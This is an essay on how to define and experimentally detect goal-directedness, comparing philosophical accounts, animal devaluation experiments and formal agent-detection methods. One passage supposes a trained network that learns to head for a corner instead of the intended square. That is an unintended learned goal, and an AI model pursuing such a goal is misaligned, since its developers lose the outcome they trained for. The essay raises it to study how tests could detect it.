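A marble at the bottom of a bowl needs no energy to stay there, but the heated house needs a continuing supply of oil and cools to the outdoor temperature once that runs out. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, with a basin of attraction around it. The marble's resting place is an attractor, but Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. A system is far from equilibrium if it would run down without a continuing flow of energy or matter.

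An experimenter can easily test this requirement by cutting off the energy supply and seeing whether the outcome lasts. The marble stays where it is, so it fails. The house cools down, and *E. coli* stops swimming and drifts away from the food, so both pass. The requirement differs from the 1943 distinction between active and passive objects, which concerned the source of energy for the object's output.

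But the house with the fixed boiler also passes, since it returns to 20 °C from above and below and stays there only while the boiler burns oil. Bedau's example of the vortex that forms as a bath drains seems to pass for the same reason, since it lasts only while water flows through it. According to McShea, Heylighen also requires some degree of autonomy or agency. That might exclude the house and the vortex, but the distinction would then depend on autonomy, which would need its own test. The standard for autonomy can't be very demanding, because CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a page about a research project in Brussels, includes thermostats among the systems that achieve goals autonomously.

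The energy requirement also suits goals that a system maintains better than goals that it reaches. Suppose a robot rolls a ball to the bottom of a valley and then switches itself off. The ball is now at equilibrium, although the robot was presumably pursuing something while it pushed. The grid network has the same problem, because its computer needs power to calculate each move, but once the network has arrived, its marker stays on the square with the power off. If the requirement is that the outcome needs energy to last, the network fails. If the system only has to use energy while it runs, the network passes, but so does every other program on the same computer.

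### A benefit to something

Bedau thinks the earlier attempts fail because they rely on the wrong kind of difference. Making a pendulum more complicated never gives it a goal. In his view, the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything.

On his account, X is good for Y if Y has interests of its own, these interests don't depend on how anyone else values Y, and X promotes them or is part of them. Water is good for a plant because a plant can be better or worse off. A vortex in a bath also needs water to continue, but it has no interests, so water isn't good for it.

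Bedau then imagines two cases in which something benefits from the marble's movement. In one, an animal gets its sense of balance from a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. In the other, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. The marble moves exactly as it did before, but it now contributes to something goal-directed. Bedau argues that the larger system's complexity doesn't make the difference, because a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system without either one thereby having a goal.

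These examples seem to show only that the marble has gained a function. Bedau himself says that the organ and the instrument are "at least parts of" goal-directed systems. The animal has the goal of keeping its balance, and the marble helps, much as a coat peg helps someone who wants to hang up a coat.

The account also gives odd results for the thermostat. Suppose the owners of the example house move away for good and leave the heating on. If someone opens a window, the boiler still compensates, but this no longer benefits anybody. Bedau adds in a note that a goal-directed system need not be of value, because a suitable person might only have believed or intended that it would be. This lets the thermostat still count as goal-directed, but only by relying on somebody's intention, which already involves a goal.

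Bedau doesn't claim that value is sufficient for goal-directedness, and he argues that it needn't be unscientific. We can investigate whether a plant is healthy. But we would learn about the plant or the owners from that investigation, and no measurement of the marble's movements could distinguish the organ from an ordinary marble in a bowl.

This is a serious drawback when the system is a trained network. If the developers want the network to reach the marked square, its success benefits them, so it can meet the requirement. But suppose the network has learned to head for the top right-hand corner, which happened to contain the marked square throughout training. Reaching the corner is no use to the developers and, unless the network has interests of its own, benefits nobody else. The requirement would then exclude the kind of unintended goal that a test should detect.

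### Self-maintenance

A plant's most obvious interest is staying alive. The organizational approach in the philosophy of biology tries to derive goals from self-maintenance without assuming anything about value.

The approach distinguishes processes from constraints. A process transforms matter or energy, and a constraint directs a process without being changed by it over the relevant period. A blood vessel, for example, directs the flow of blood. Over a longer period, the body has to repair the vessel using oxygen and nutrients that the blood brings. An organism has a set of constraints in which each one depends on at least one other, and at least one other depends on it. The approach calls this closure of constraints. The heart needs oxygen from the lungs, for instance, and the lungs need blood from the heart. On this view, the organism's goal is its own continued existence.

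The marble fails because it does nothing to make or repair the bowl. The bacterium passes. Cuciniello gives the example of the proteins that switch *E. coli*'s genes for digesting lactose on and off. A mechanistic explanation describes how the proteins act on the DNA, and a teleological one adds that they do so to keep the cell alive as its food supply changes. The thermostat also fails, because the strip and the boiler don't produce or repair each other. Supporters of the approach may well accept this, since they are mainly interested in organisms.

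A hurricane is a borderline case. McShea and Babcock point out that it forms its own eye and eye wall, which help to keep the air flowing and so maintain the storm. McShea reports that two leading proponents of the approach, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, concede that it might be reasonable to call some non-living systems of this kind teleological, though in a different sense from organisms. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas look for the difference in how self-organizing processes combine. Each process tends to undermine itself, but two linked processes can restrain this tendency by each producing the conditions the other needs.

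Cuciniello argues that the approach succeeds only for a narrow kind of goal. Critics had objected that an organism as a whole can't control its parts, since some particular part always does the controlling. A defender of the approach can reply that the whole is just the relations between the parts, and Cuciniello thinks this reply works in physiology. For example, if someone loses a kidney, the other grows larger and takes over its work, which preserves the arrangement that the body's parts depend on.

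The answer works less well for development. A tadpole that becomes a frog dismantles its own gills and tail, which is odd if its goal is to maintain its present organization. Bich and Derek Skillings reply that the animal maintains itself at every stage, while regulatory systems control the changes from one stage to the next. Cuciniello asks where these regulatory systems get their goals. Proponents sometimes say the systems evolved, but then the goals come from natural selection, not from the organism's present organization. Cuciniello tentatively suggests treating the whole lineage as one organized system over time, but thinks this needs a fuller defence.

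So the approach gives a plausible physical account of self-maintenance, but it leaves much of what organisms do unexplained. An experimenter also can't use it to determine whether a bacterium is directed at a higher food concentration or at something that usually accompanies it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to account for more specific goals by treating them as temporary attractors in an organism's behaviour, nested within its overall self-maintenance.

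A trained network fails the self-maintenance requirement because it doesn't make its chips, supply its electricity or repair its weights. It would fail even if it found its way round every new wall to the marked square. Self-maintenance may help to decide whether a system is alive or has interests of its own, but whether it steers towards an outcome seems to be a separate question.

The table compares the five requirements, using the version of Nagel's that depends on false signals.

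| Requirement | Marble | Fixed boiler | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Grid network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a signal that could be false | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Internal program | Fails | Fails | Passes only if the dial counts | Passes | Passes |
| Outcome needs a flow of energy | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails on a strict reading |
| Outcome benefits something | Fails, unless someone uses it | Passes if someone lives there | Passes if someone lives there | Usually passes | Passes if someone wants the outcome |
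| Self-maintenance | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

All five exclude an ordinary marble, but only the first also excludes the fixed boiler while clearly keeping the thermostat and the bacterium.

### Accepting the marble by degrees

McShea accepts that the marble is slightly goal-directed, so he sees no need to exclude it. In what he calls field theory, goal-directed systems generally consist of a small thing moving or changing inside a larger structure that guides it. A homing torpedo moves through the sound coming from a ship, and a sea turtle uses the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it was born. A dung beetle steers by the Milky Way as it rolls its ball of dung away from the pile. Because the field extends well beyond the thing it guides, it can correct the thing's course wherever it starts and wherever a disturbance sends it. The marble moves within the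 earth's gravitational field.

He can do this consistently because field theory is a generalization from known cases, not a definition. It claims that fields produce persistence and plasticity, which are typical signs of goal-directedness. Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. McShea and Babcock rank systems partly by how many nested levels of structure they have. The marble has a single level, a solid object within a field. A bacterium in a food gradient has further structures and signals inside it, and a beetle has many more levels, with separate systems for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and regulating its body.

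This partly answers Nagel's worry that the term would apply to almost everything. A term can apply widely and still be useful if what it describes comes in degrees, as temperature does. Field theory also doesn't require goal-directedness to have appeared suddenly when life began. McShea acknowledges that some will think the theory makes goal-directedness too commonplace, and replies that there may be less to goal-directedness than our intuitions suggest.

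But a theory of degrees needs a scale, and the available scales give different rankings. The marble ranks above *E. coli* on Lee and McShea's measures but below it on the count of levels. McShea says a complete measure might also include the complexity of the field and how precisely the system can follow it. He doesn't say how to combine these into one number, so for now the ranking depends largely on judgement.

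The theory also counts some unlikely systems as goal-directed. McShea describes a helium atom in a balloon that someone moves 10 feet north. The atom bounces about at random, but on average it moves north with the balloon, wherever inside it started. He treats the balloon's wall as a field that directs the atom. But the atom moves north only because the balloon carries it, and the balloon would carry it south just as readily, so it is hard to see what we gain by calling the atom even slightly goal-directed.

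The bacterium shows that the field can't be the whole explanation. McShea notes that another species, with different chemical sensors, can swim randomly in the same gradient. The gradient contains information about where the food is, but only some cells respond to it by moving toward the food. McShea doesn't deny that internal mechanisms matter, and says that engineers who prefer the feedback account would agree with him about how a torpedo works.

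The ranking is difficult to apply to a neural network. The grid could serve as the field, since it surrounds the network's position and the picture of it shows the way from any square. But the network's layers are arranged in sequence rather than nested, so a network with fifty layers isn't obviously more nested than one with five. Training changes the weights but usually not the arrangement of layers, so a network that always reaches the marked square would have the same number of levels as an untrained copy that wanders at random.

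## Identifying the goal when it is missed or several fit

A cat crouches by a mousehole for an hour, no mouse comes out, and the cat leaves. Israel Scheffler pointed out that little in the cat's behaviour supports the usual explanation, that it was trying to catch a mouse. It caught nothing, and it would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared. Counting recoveries doesn't help much here, because that method requires a candidate goal that the system sometimes reaches.

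Several of the mid-century definitions are what the philosopher Lowell Nissen called "trial and success" theories, which infer a goal from past successes. Observers who have seen cats catch mice by various routes and despite obstacles ascribe the same goal to other crouching cats. But past successes can suggest the wrong goal. Suppose a cat has crouched by a mouse hole on 20 days, catching a mouse on 8 of them and getting cream from a sympathetic owner on the other 12. Its record would suggest that it crouches for cream. The method also fails for a machine that always overshoots its target, or a person searching for something that doesn't exist, because neither has any past successes.

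Tugby supposes that his baby son sometimes cried at night while his parents slept through it, so nothing followed that could show whether the baby wanted milk, play or a cuddle. He argues that if having a goal consists in behaving in a certain pattern, and the pattern fits all three goals equally well, then nothing makes one of them the real goal, so the difficulty is more than our ignorance. Defenders of the system-property theory can't appeal to the baby's intentions any more than to an engineer's.

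### What the cat would have done

One repair is to use counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Scheffler also described a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. If the door had opened, the dog would have gone out, so we can say that its goal was to get out. Sommerhoff and Nagel already relied on counterfactuals to some extent. Tugby thinks they are the system-property theory's best chance of dealing with failure, but he doubts they succeed.

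Under the simplest definition, the cat is hunting a mouse if and only if it would catch a mouse that appeared. But if the owner would offer the cat salmon the moment a mouse came out, the cat would turn to the salmon and the mouse would escape. The definition therefore implies that the cat was never hunting a mouse, even though nobody had yet offered it anything. The dog raises the same problem if it is freezing outside, because it might feel the cold on its nose and stay in the cave.

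Philosophers have had similar trouble with dispositions such as fragility. We might say that a wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact, so that the wire is live until something touches it but no current would ever flow. David Lewis fixed the definition by supposing that the wire keeps the relevant internal property long enough for it to have its effect. Similarly, we would suppose that the cat's physical and psychological state stays the same for as long as a chase takes. The salmon then makes no difference, because it works by changing what the cat wants.

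But some interference comes from outside. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that aims to kill but systematically misses, usually only wounding its prey. Tugby suggests that unusual shadows cast by the prey might disorientate the bird without changing its internal state. If another animal appeared, the bird would wound it, so the counterfactual test identifies wounding as the goal. The cream example has the opposite problem, because the cat would pursue cream if it appeared, and the test therefore credits it with a goal that its crouching never had.

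Andrew Woodfield considered adding a proviso that no obstacles are present. The possible obstacles are endless, so we can't list them all. If we define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome, the claim becomes "the cat would catch a mouse unless something prevented it", which is true of any system and any outcome. Even a marble in a bowl would climb to the rim unless something, in this case gravity, prevented it. Referring to "ideal conditions" is no better, because we have to know the goal to say which conditions are ideal. A hard frost, for example, is bad for a dog that wants to leave the cave but irrelevant if the dog wants to stay.

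Tugby also asks what makes the counterfactuals true. If the dog would go through the door because it wants to get out, then the goal explains the counterfactual, whereas Nagel needs the counterfactual to explain the goal. A defender of Nagel could reply that the dog's nerves and muscles make the counterfactual true, and Tugby doesn't rule out this kind of answer.

These objections seem more serious for a definition than for an experiment. An experimenter can state the conditions in advance, for example that there is no other food in the room and that a toy mouse will appear at 20 random times. The results then apply only to those conditions, but they are still useful. The cream is a harder problem, because a cat that would go after either the mouse or the cream will pass a test for both goals under any ordinary conditions. It would be more informative to find out what the crouching depends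 on. If someone blocks the mousehole while the cat is watching and the cat leaves, it was probably not waiting for cream.

### Powers, inner representations and history

Tugby suggests that counterfactuals are only evidence of a goal. Many philosophers now regard fragility as a real property of a glass, a "power" directed at breaking even if the glass never breaks. A goal could similarly be a power that a complex system can exercise from different starting points and despite obstacles. The salmon would then keep the cat from exercising this power without affecting whether the cat had it beforehand.

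This deals with failure but gives up Nagel's aim of explaining goals in terms that don't already involve them. Proponents also disagree about what it means for a power to be directed at something. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about a unicorn, while others treat it as a relation between properties or as a basic fact with no further explanation. Tugby acknowledges that impossible goals may be a problem, presumably because nothing has the power to do the impossible. The theory allows for a fact about whether the cat was after a mouse or cream, but an experimenter would have to discover it in the same way as before.

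In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) prefers to look for a representation of the goal inside the system, which could serve as the reference value in a feedback loop. The representation need not be conscious, and it can exist even when the goal is out of reach. It can also identify the goal when several fit the behavior, because a representation of a mouse differs from one of cream.

It is hard to decide what counts as a representation. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything, though perhaps the position of its dial represents 20 °C. Okasha isn't sure that the idea covers development, since some state of a tadpole's genome would have to represent a frog. If the processes people call goal-directed turn out to have no such feature in common, he would conclude that they don't form a natural kind. Clever behaviour is also an unreliable sign of representation. *Portia*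 spiders seem to survey the route before they make a detour on which they lose sight of their prey. Experiments have shown that they follow a simple rule about the horizontal lines in view.

Another approach identifies the goal from the system's history. Larry Wright held that a behaviour is for the sake of an outcome if it tends to produce the outcome and occurs because it does. Ruth Millikan and others appealed to natural selection for the explanation, defining a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it. This approach can identify a goal even when it is usually missed. Most sperm never reach an egg, but sperm swim because enough earlier sperm reached one by swimming. The approach also favours the mouse over the cream, because cats' ancestors ate small animals long before people gave cats cream. Learning or training can provide the same kind of history over a shorter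 period.

However, the outcome that explains why a behaviour exists may not be the one the behaviour is directed at. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He said their goal was to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters could confirm with artificial lights, while the movement's function was to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the benefit was more likely avoiding predators, but either benefit differs from the goal. Under a lamp, the plankton would presumably follow the light even towards a predator. If we identified goals by their history, we would name the benefit instead of what the plankton were following. Similarly, we would name the rewarded goal for a network that had learned to follow something else.

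Evolutionary history also leaves several candidates for the goal. Catching a mouse lets a cat eat it, which nourishes the cat and so helps it raise kittens. If raising kittens gave cats an evolutionary advantage, so did each step that led to it. Okasha notes that choosing one effect from such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and says the same is probably true of "the" goal.

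### Making a food unattractive

Psychologists who study animals have a method for separating candidate goals without settling this dispute. They use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that stems from something like beliefs and desires. Okasha points out that an insect flying towards a light would count as goal-directed for Nagel but not for these psychologists. A system can therefore fail their test and still be goal-directed in Nagel's broader sense.

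The method is called outcome devaluation. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a version with two foods, which works as follows:

1. A rat learns to perform two actions, one of which produces grain pellets and the other sugar pellets.
2. In a different cage, the rat has free access to 15 grams of one of the foods for an hour, so that it has had enough of that food in particular.
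3. The rat immediately goes back to the first cage for 10 minutes. It can perform both actions, but neither produces any food.
4. The experimenters offer the rat both foods and measure how much it eats, to check that it has really gone off one of them.

The experimenters then repeat the test with the other food. If the rat consistently favours the action that used to produce the food it still wants, it must have learned which action produced which food.

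The rat gets no food during the test, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier. If it did get food, it might press a lever, taste a pellet it no longer wanted, and gradually press less, which would show only that an unpleasant result discourages pressing. For a similar reason, the experimenters change the food's value in a different cage, so that pressing a lever is never followed by food the rat no longer wants.

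In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a single lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether they pressed or not. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food. When tested without food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group in both experiments.

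The control group rules out several other explanations. Both groups had eaten both foods during training, and both had learned to dislike one of them. If the aversion had only made the rats avoid the cage, or food in general, the two groups should have pressed about equally. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The remaining difference was whether pressing had produced the food the rats now disliked.

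Suppose, for example, both groups pressed 100 times per session in training, and in the test the control group pressed 70 times and the experimental group 40. The fall from 100 to 70 could come from the lack of food or from a general effect of the aversion. Only the further fall from 70 to 40 is evidence that the rats had been pressing for that particular food. Without a control group, an experimenter would have attributed the whole fall of 60 presses to the change in the food's value.

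### When pressing becomes a habit

Devaluing a reward sometimes does not change what an animal chooses. The rats in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* could choose between cocaine and the sweetener saccharin, and they chose cocaine only about 27% of the time. The experimenters then made some of them ill with lithium chloride after they drank saccharin. Over three days of this treatment, these rats' saccharin intake fell from 26.9 millilitres to 4.3. But in a test with neither reward available, they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, as did the rats with no aversion.

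Psychologists call such behaviour a habit because the situation triggers it, whatever the outcome is currently worth to the animal. Anyone judging by past success would have wrongly concluded that the rats were pressing the lever to get saccharin, since pressing it had reliably produced saccharin and the rats had clearly liked it.

Dickinson argued that an action becomes a habit when the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, not because of the amount of training by itself. Suppose that food becomes available after a random interval averaging 30 seconds, that the next press collects it, and that a new interval then begins. A rat that presses 10 times a minute, at random moments, will get about 1.7 pellets a minute, and one that presses 40 times a minute will get only about 1.9. If every tenth press produced a pellet instead, the same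 increase in pressing would raise the supply from 1 pellet a minute to 4. On Dickinson's account, the random interval is more likely to produce a habit, so the same activity can be an action or a habit depending on the training.

This is probably not the whole explanation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes rats that pressed a lever to earn food at random intervals averaging 30 seconds, but only while a tone was playing. The rats had 4, 22 or 66 training sessions before the experimenters gave them an aversion to the food. Pressing fell in every case, so even 66 sessions on this schedule had not made it independent of the food's value.

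Habits have been even harder to produce in people. Many studies have found that extended training alone can give rats habits, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to induce them in humans. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried the other standard test. In this test, responding, which had earned the reward, now prevents it, and a person acting out of habit should keep responding anyway. The test didn't detect the change to habit either.

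In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that inadequate devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Suppose someone rates their desire for chocolate at 8 out of 10, eats some, and then rates it at 6. If they keep pressing a button for chocolate, they may still want it. The saccharin experiment is less open to this objection because the rats' intake had fallen by 84%. In general, though, long practice is weak evidence that a behaviour has lost its goal. An experimenter who finds no effect of devaluation should first check that the outcome has lost its value.

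### What a change in value settles

Devaluation can identify a goal even when the animal doesn't reach it. The rat gets nothing for pressing during the test, but the experimenter can still work out which food it was pressing for. The method also avoids the problem of the cream, because it doesn't depend on what the animal would pursue if given the chance. A hungry rat will eat the free food, but putting it off that food reduces its pressing less than putting it off the food it earned by pressing. We could test the cat in a similar way by giving it all the cream it wanted on some days and all it wanted of another food on others, and seeing whether it was less likely to go to the mousehole on the cream days.

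The result also implies that the rats had stored some information about which food pressing produced. If training had only linked seeing the lever to pressing it, the two groups in the 1981 experiments should have behaved alike, because nothing in that link would distinguish one food from another. This supports Okasha's approach, at least for rats, and counts against determining the goal by training alone, since both groups had learned to press in the same way. A supporter of the historical view could include the later aversion in the history, but would then have to explain why a few bad experiences with a food outweigh the many occasions when pressing produced it.

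The devaluation test doesn't establish how specific the goal is. An aversion affects a pellet's taste, smell and texture together, so the rat might have been pressing the lever for any of these. A second food with the same taste but a different texture could help separate taste from texture, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. If devaluation makes no difference, the rat may be pressing out of habit or for food of any kind.

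Devaluation also does not define a goal. According to Okasha, Dickinson requires a goal-directed action to be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, which assumes that we already know what a goal is. In practice, experimenters avoid this circularity by measuring how much the animal eats, but they are then inferring what it wants from its eating.

Dickinson also requires the animal to be sensitive to the causal connection between action and outcome. A rat might approach a feeder because it smells of sugar, and stop after developing an aversion to sugar, without having learned that approaching brings food. To meet the requirement, the animal must be able to learn that a different action now produces the food. Okasha thinks this is too demanding, because an animal could act on something like a desire without being able to reason about causes.

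The test is also hard to apply to anything other than animals that learn. There is no obvious way to give a single *E. coli* cell an aversion to an attractant. Turning a thermostat's dial gives it a new target but does not show us which target it had before.

### How a behaviour starts, adjusts and stops

Barandiaran and Rama proposed in 2025 that a behaviour is directed at a goal only if the goal shapes how the behaviour starts, adjusts and stops. If someone walking down the street finds a 50-euro note and bends down to pick it up, the bending is directed at the note, but the walk was not, because it didn't start with the note as its goal. The requirement to adjust is close to persistence and plasticity, so the main addition is the attention to stopping.

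After succeeding, the agent should move on to something else. After failing, it might try again with a small change, try a different method, or give up and turn to another goal. Repeated behavior may or may not be goal-directed. Someone who knocks on a door several times is probably trying to get an answer, but a faulty washing machine keeps repeating its cycle regardless of whether the clothes are clean.

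The bird of prey's first strike would be the same whether it was aiming to wound or to kill, but its behaviour afterwards helps show which. A bird aiming to wound should lose interest once its prey is injured, whereas one aiming to kill should strike again or change its approach. Mayr similarly described a goal as an endpoint that stops the process.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that infants start making at about 8 months old and usually stop making at around 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches in A again. Infants make this mistake more often when the toy has been hidden in A more times.

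Two observations fit the goal of getting the toy much better than the goal of reaching A. Infants look at the people around them more often after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. Experimental psychologists have also told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants go straight from A to B. If we recorded only where the infant searched, we might conclude that its goal was to reach A and that it succeeded. On Barandiaran and Rama's interpretation, the infant's goal is to get the toy, but the habit of reaching towards A conflicts with that goal and temporarily overrides it.

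The most important evidence is scarce, because hardly any published record has been found of what infants do immediately after searching in the wrong place. Stopping can also be ambiguous. If a cat leaves a mousehole after drinking a bowl of cream, it may have been waiting for cream, or it may be too full to hunt.

The proposal also faces the problem of counterfactuals. An infant that finds the toy at once shows none of the ways it might have responded to failure, so Barandiaran and Rama have to include adjustments it would have made if it had failed. They leave open whether these possibilities are dispositions, representations or something else.

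They also exclude machines whose goals come only from a designer or user. A robot that halts after completing a task may just be following an instruction to halt, and in their view success has to matter to the network of habits that makes up the agent. An experimenter can drop that requirement and still use the rest of the method, for example by moving the target after the robot has halted and checking whether the robot starts again.

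## Comparing goal-based predictions with rival explanations

A crouching cat's behaviour may fit two or three goals, but if we allow any utility function, every behaviour fits at least one. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes AI researcher Rohin Shah's version of this argument, which uses a creature that just twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other sequence, the creature maximizes its utility. Abel and colleagues mention an even simpler case, a utility function that gives every outcome zero. This function fits any behaviour because no action is worse than any other.

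Because of this triviality problem, a goal has to predict a system's behaviour better than some rival explanation, not just fit it. Whether the system counts as goal-directed depends on the rival chosen. Researchers have compared goals with mechanical rules, lucky accidents and chance, and the three comparisons give different results even for a thermostat.

### Predicting from beliefs and desires

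In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. This lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but not if the clock has been filled with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act accordingly. A chess opponent usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of the legal moves.

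For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. This seems to include every object, but Dennett excludes those for which the stance adds no predictive power. A lectern behaves just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

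Dennett argues that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works if we do is an objective fact that doesn't depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning desires, and the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people in the same way, particle by particle. Dennett replies that Martians who saw only particles wouldn't notice when different movements were ways of doing the same thing. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares in General Motors with any of countless finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market. The Martians would also need far more calculation to make some predictions. If a human overhears a woman on the phone asking someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner to pick up a bottle of wine, the human can predict that two people will get out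 of a car within the hour, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian could reach the same prediction only by calculating what would happen at every junction on the way.

This seems right, but to settle a borderline case we also need to know what to compare the goal-based predictions with and how much better they have to be.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the comparison into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule linking its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground. Such a desire wouldn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a huge list of weights,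 whereas "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then:

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Here A and D are the probabilities that the agent and device hypotheses, respectively, gave to the system's actions. Each hypothesis is a weighted average of many more specific ones. In the most general version, each extra bit in a specific hypothesis's description halves its weight. This handles the twitching creature the same way Yudkowsky's answer handles the coin flips, because a goal that lists the twitches doesn't shorten the description.

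Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version on a marker that moved around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. The device hypothesis covered rules that determined each move from the previous move and the kind of square directly ahead. With four possible previous moves and six kinds of square, each rule covered 24 situations. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability each hypothesis assigned to a path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

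| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the straight path the gap is 6.85, so the moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. The path that changed direction counts as an agent's only because the calculation allowed for a change of goal. Without that allowance, the agent figure is 92.1 and the device hypothesis fits the path better.

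The last row shows a weakness of the method, which assumes that one of the two hypotheses must be right. The method therefore gives a 92% probability that the marker is a device, even though treating all four moves as equally likely would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis.

The result also depends on what each hypothesis can use without adding to its length. Listing all 2,352 moves for the open 7-by-7 grid takes 4,704 bits, at two bits per move. "Head for the marked square" is far shorter, but only if the description language already includes a way of planning routes. Orseau and colleagues note that with one choice of weights, this built-in planning could make everything look like an agent, and they suggest an extra penalty on goals to compensate. With another choice, a device's rule can contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the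 length of that planner.

In either case, the method compares descriptions of behaviour, so like the recovery tests it can't distinguish stored moves from a comparison of routes.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so the method may wrongly classify it as an agent. They also point out that if a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for any goal to shorten it.

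On their own definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that had set its price to maximize profit would probably change it on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. (Philosophers use counterfactuals to define goals too, but here the experimenter changes the effects of actions instead of asking whether the system would succeed.)

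Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse should go back to choosing right.

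The same procedure can identify which outcome the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter gives it cheese on half the runs, wherever it ends up. If it only wants cheese, changes in the ice should no longer affect its choice. If it still adapts to the ice, it must care about which square it reaches. This could help when a network's moves equally fit two goals, reaching a gap in a wall and reaching the marked square beyond it.

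The mouse must be able to learn about each change, for example through many repeated runs, which makes the test very strict for simple machines. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat works as before and cools a room that is already cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They reach the same conclusion about most trained networks. Suppose someone swaps the grid network's controls so that "left" moves it right. Training with the swapped controls would have produced a different policy, but a network with fixed weights keeps choosing the old moves. A single *E. coli* cell presumably fails too, because its rule for tumbling would stay the same if long runs started taking it away from food.

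A system that fails this test can still show persistence and plasticity. The thermostat, for example, still compensates for an open window. But it cannot choose its rule according to the rule's effects, and choosing that way is closer to what we usually mean by acting for a reason.

It can also be unclear whether a policy has changed. MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes there. We can describe the mouse as following one fixed rule, "go to the cheese", wherever the cheese is. We can also treat the cheese's position as part of how the world works, so that the mouse adopts a new rule whenever the position changes. The procedure finds an agent under the second description but not the first, although both describe the same mouse. The same question would arise for a language model that adjusted its moves after reading that the controls were reversed.

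Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly under several assumptions. One is that agents respond to every change in the best possible way, but real mice often won't.

### Scoring predictions against chance

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a utility function predicts a system's actions than chance does. To allow for imperfect systems, the calculation uses the most random (maximum entropy) policy for each level of success a system could have. The prediction then assumes nothing beyond the goal and how well the system achieves it.

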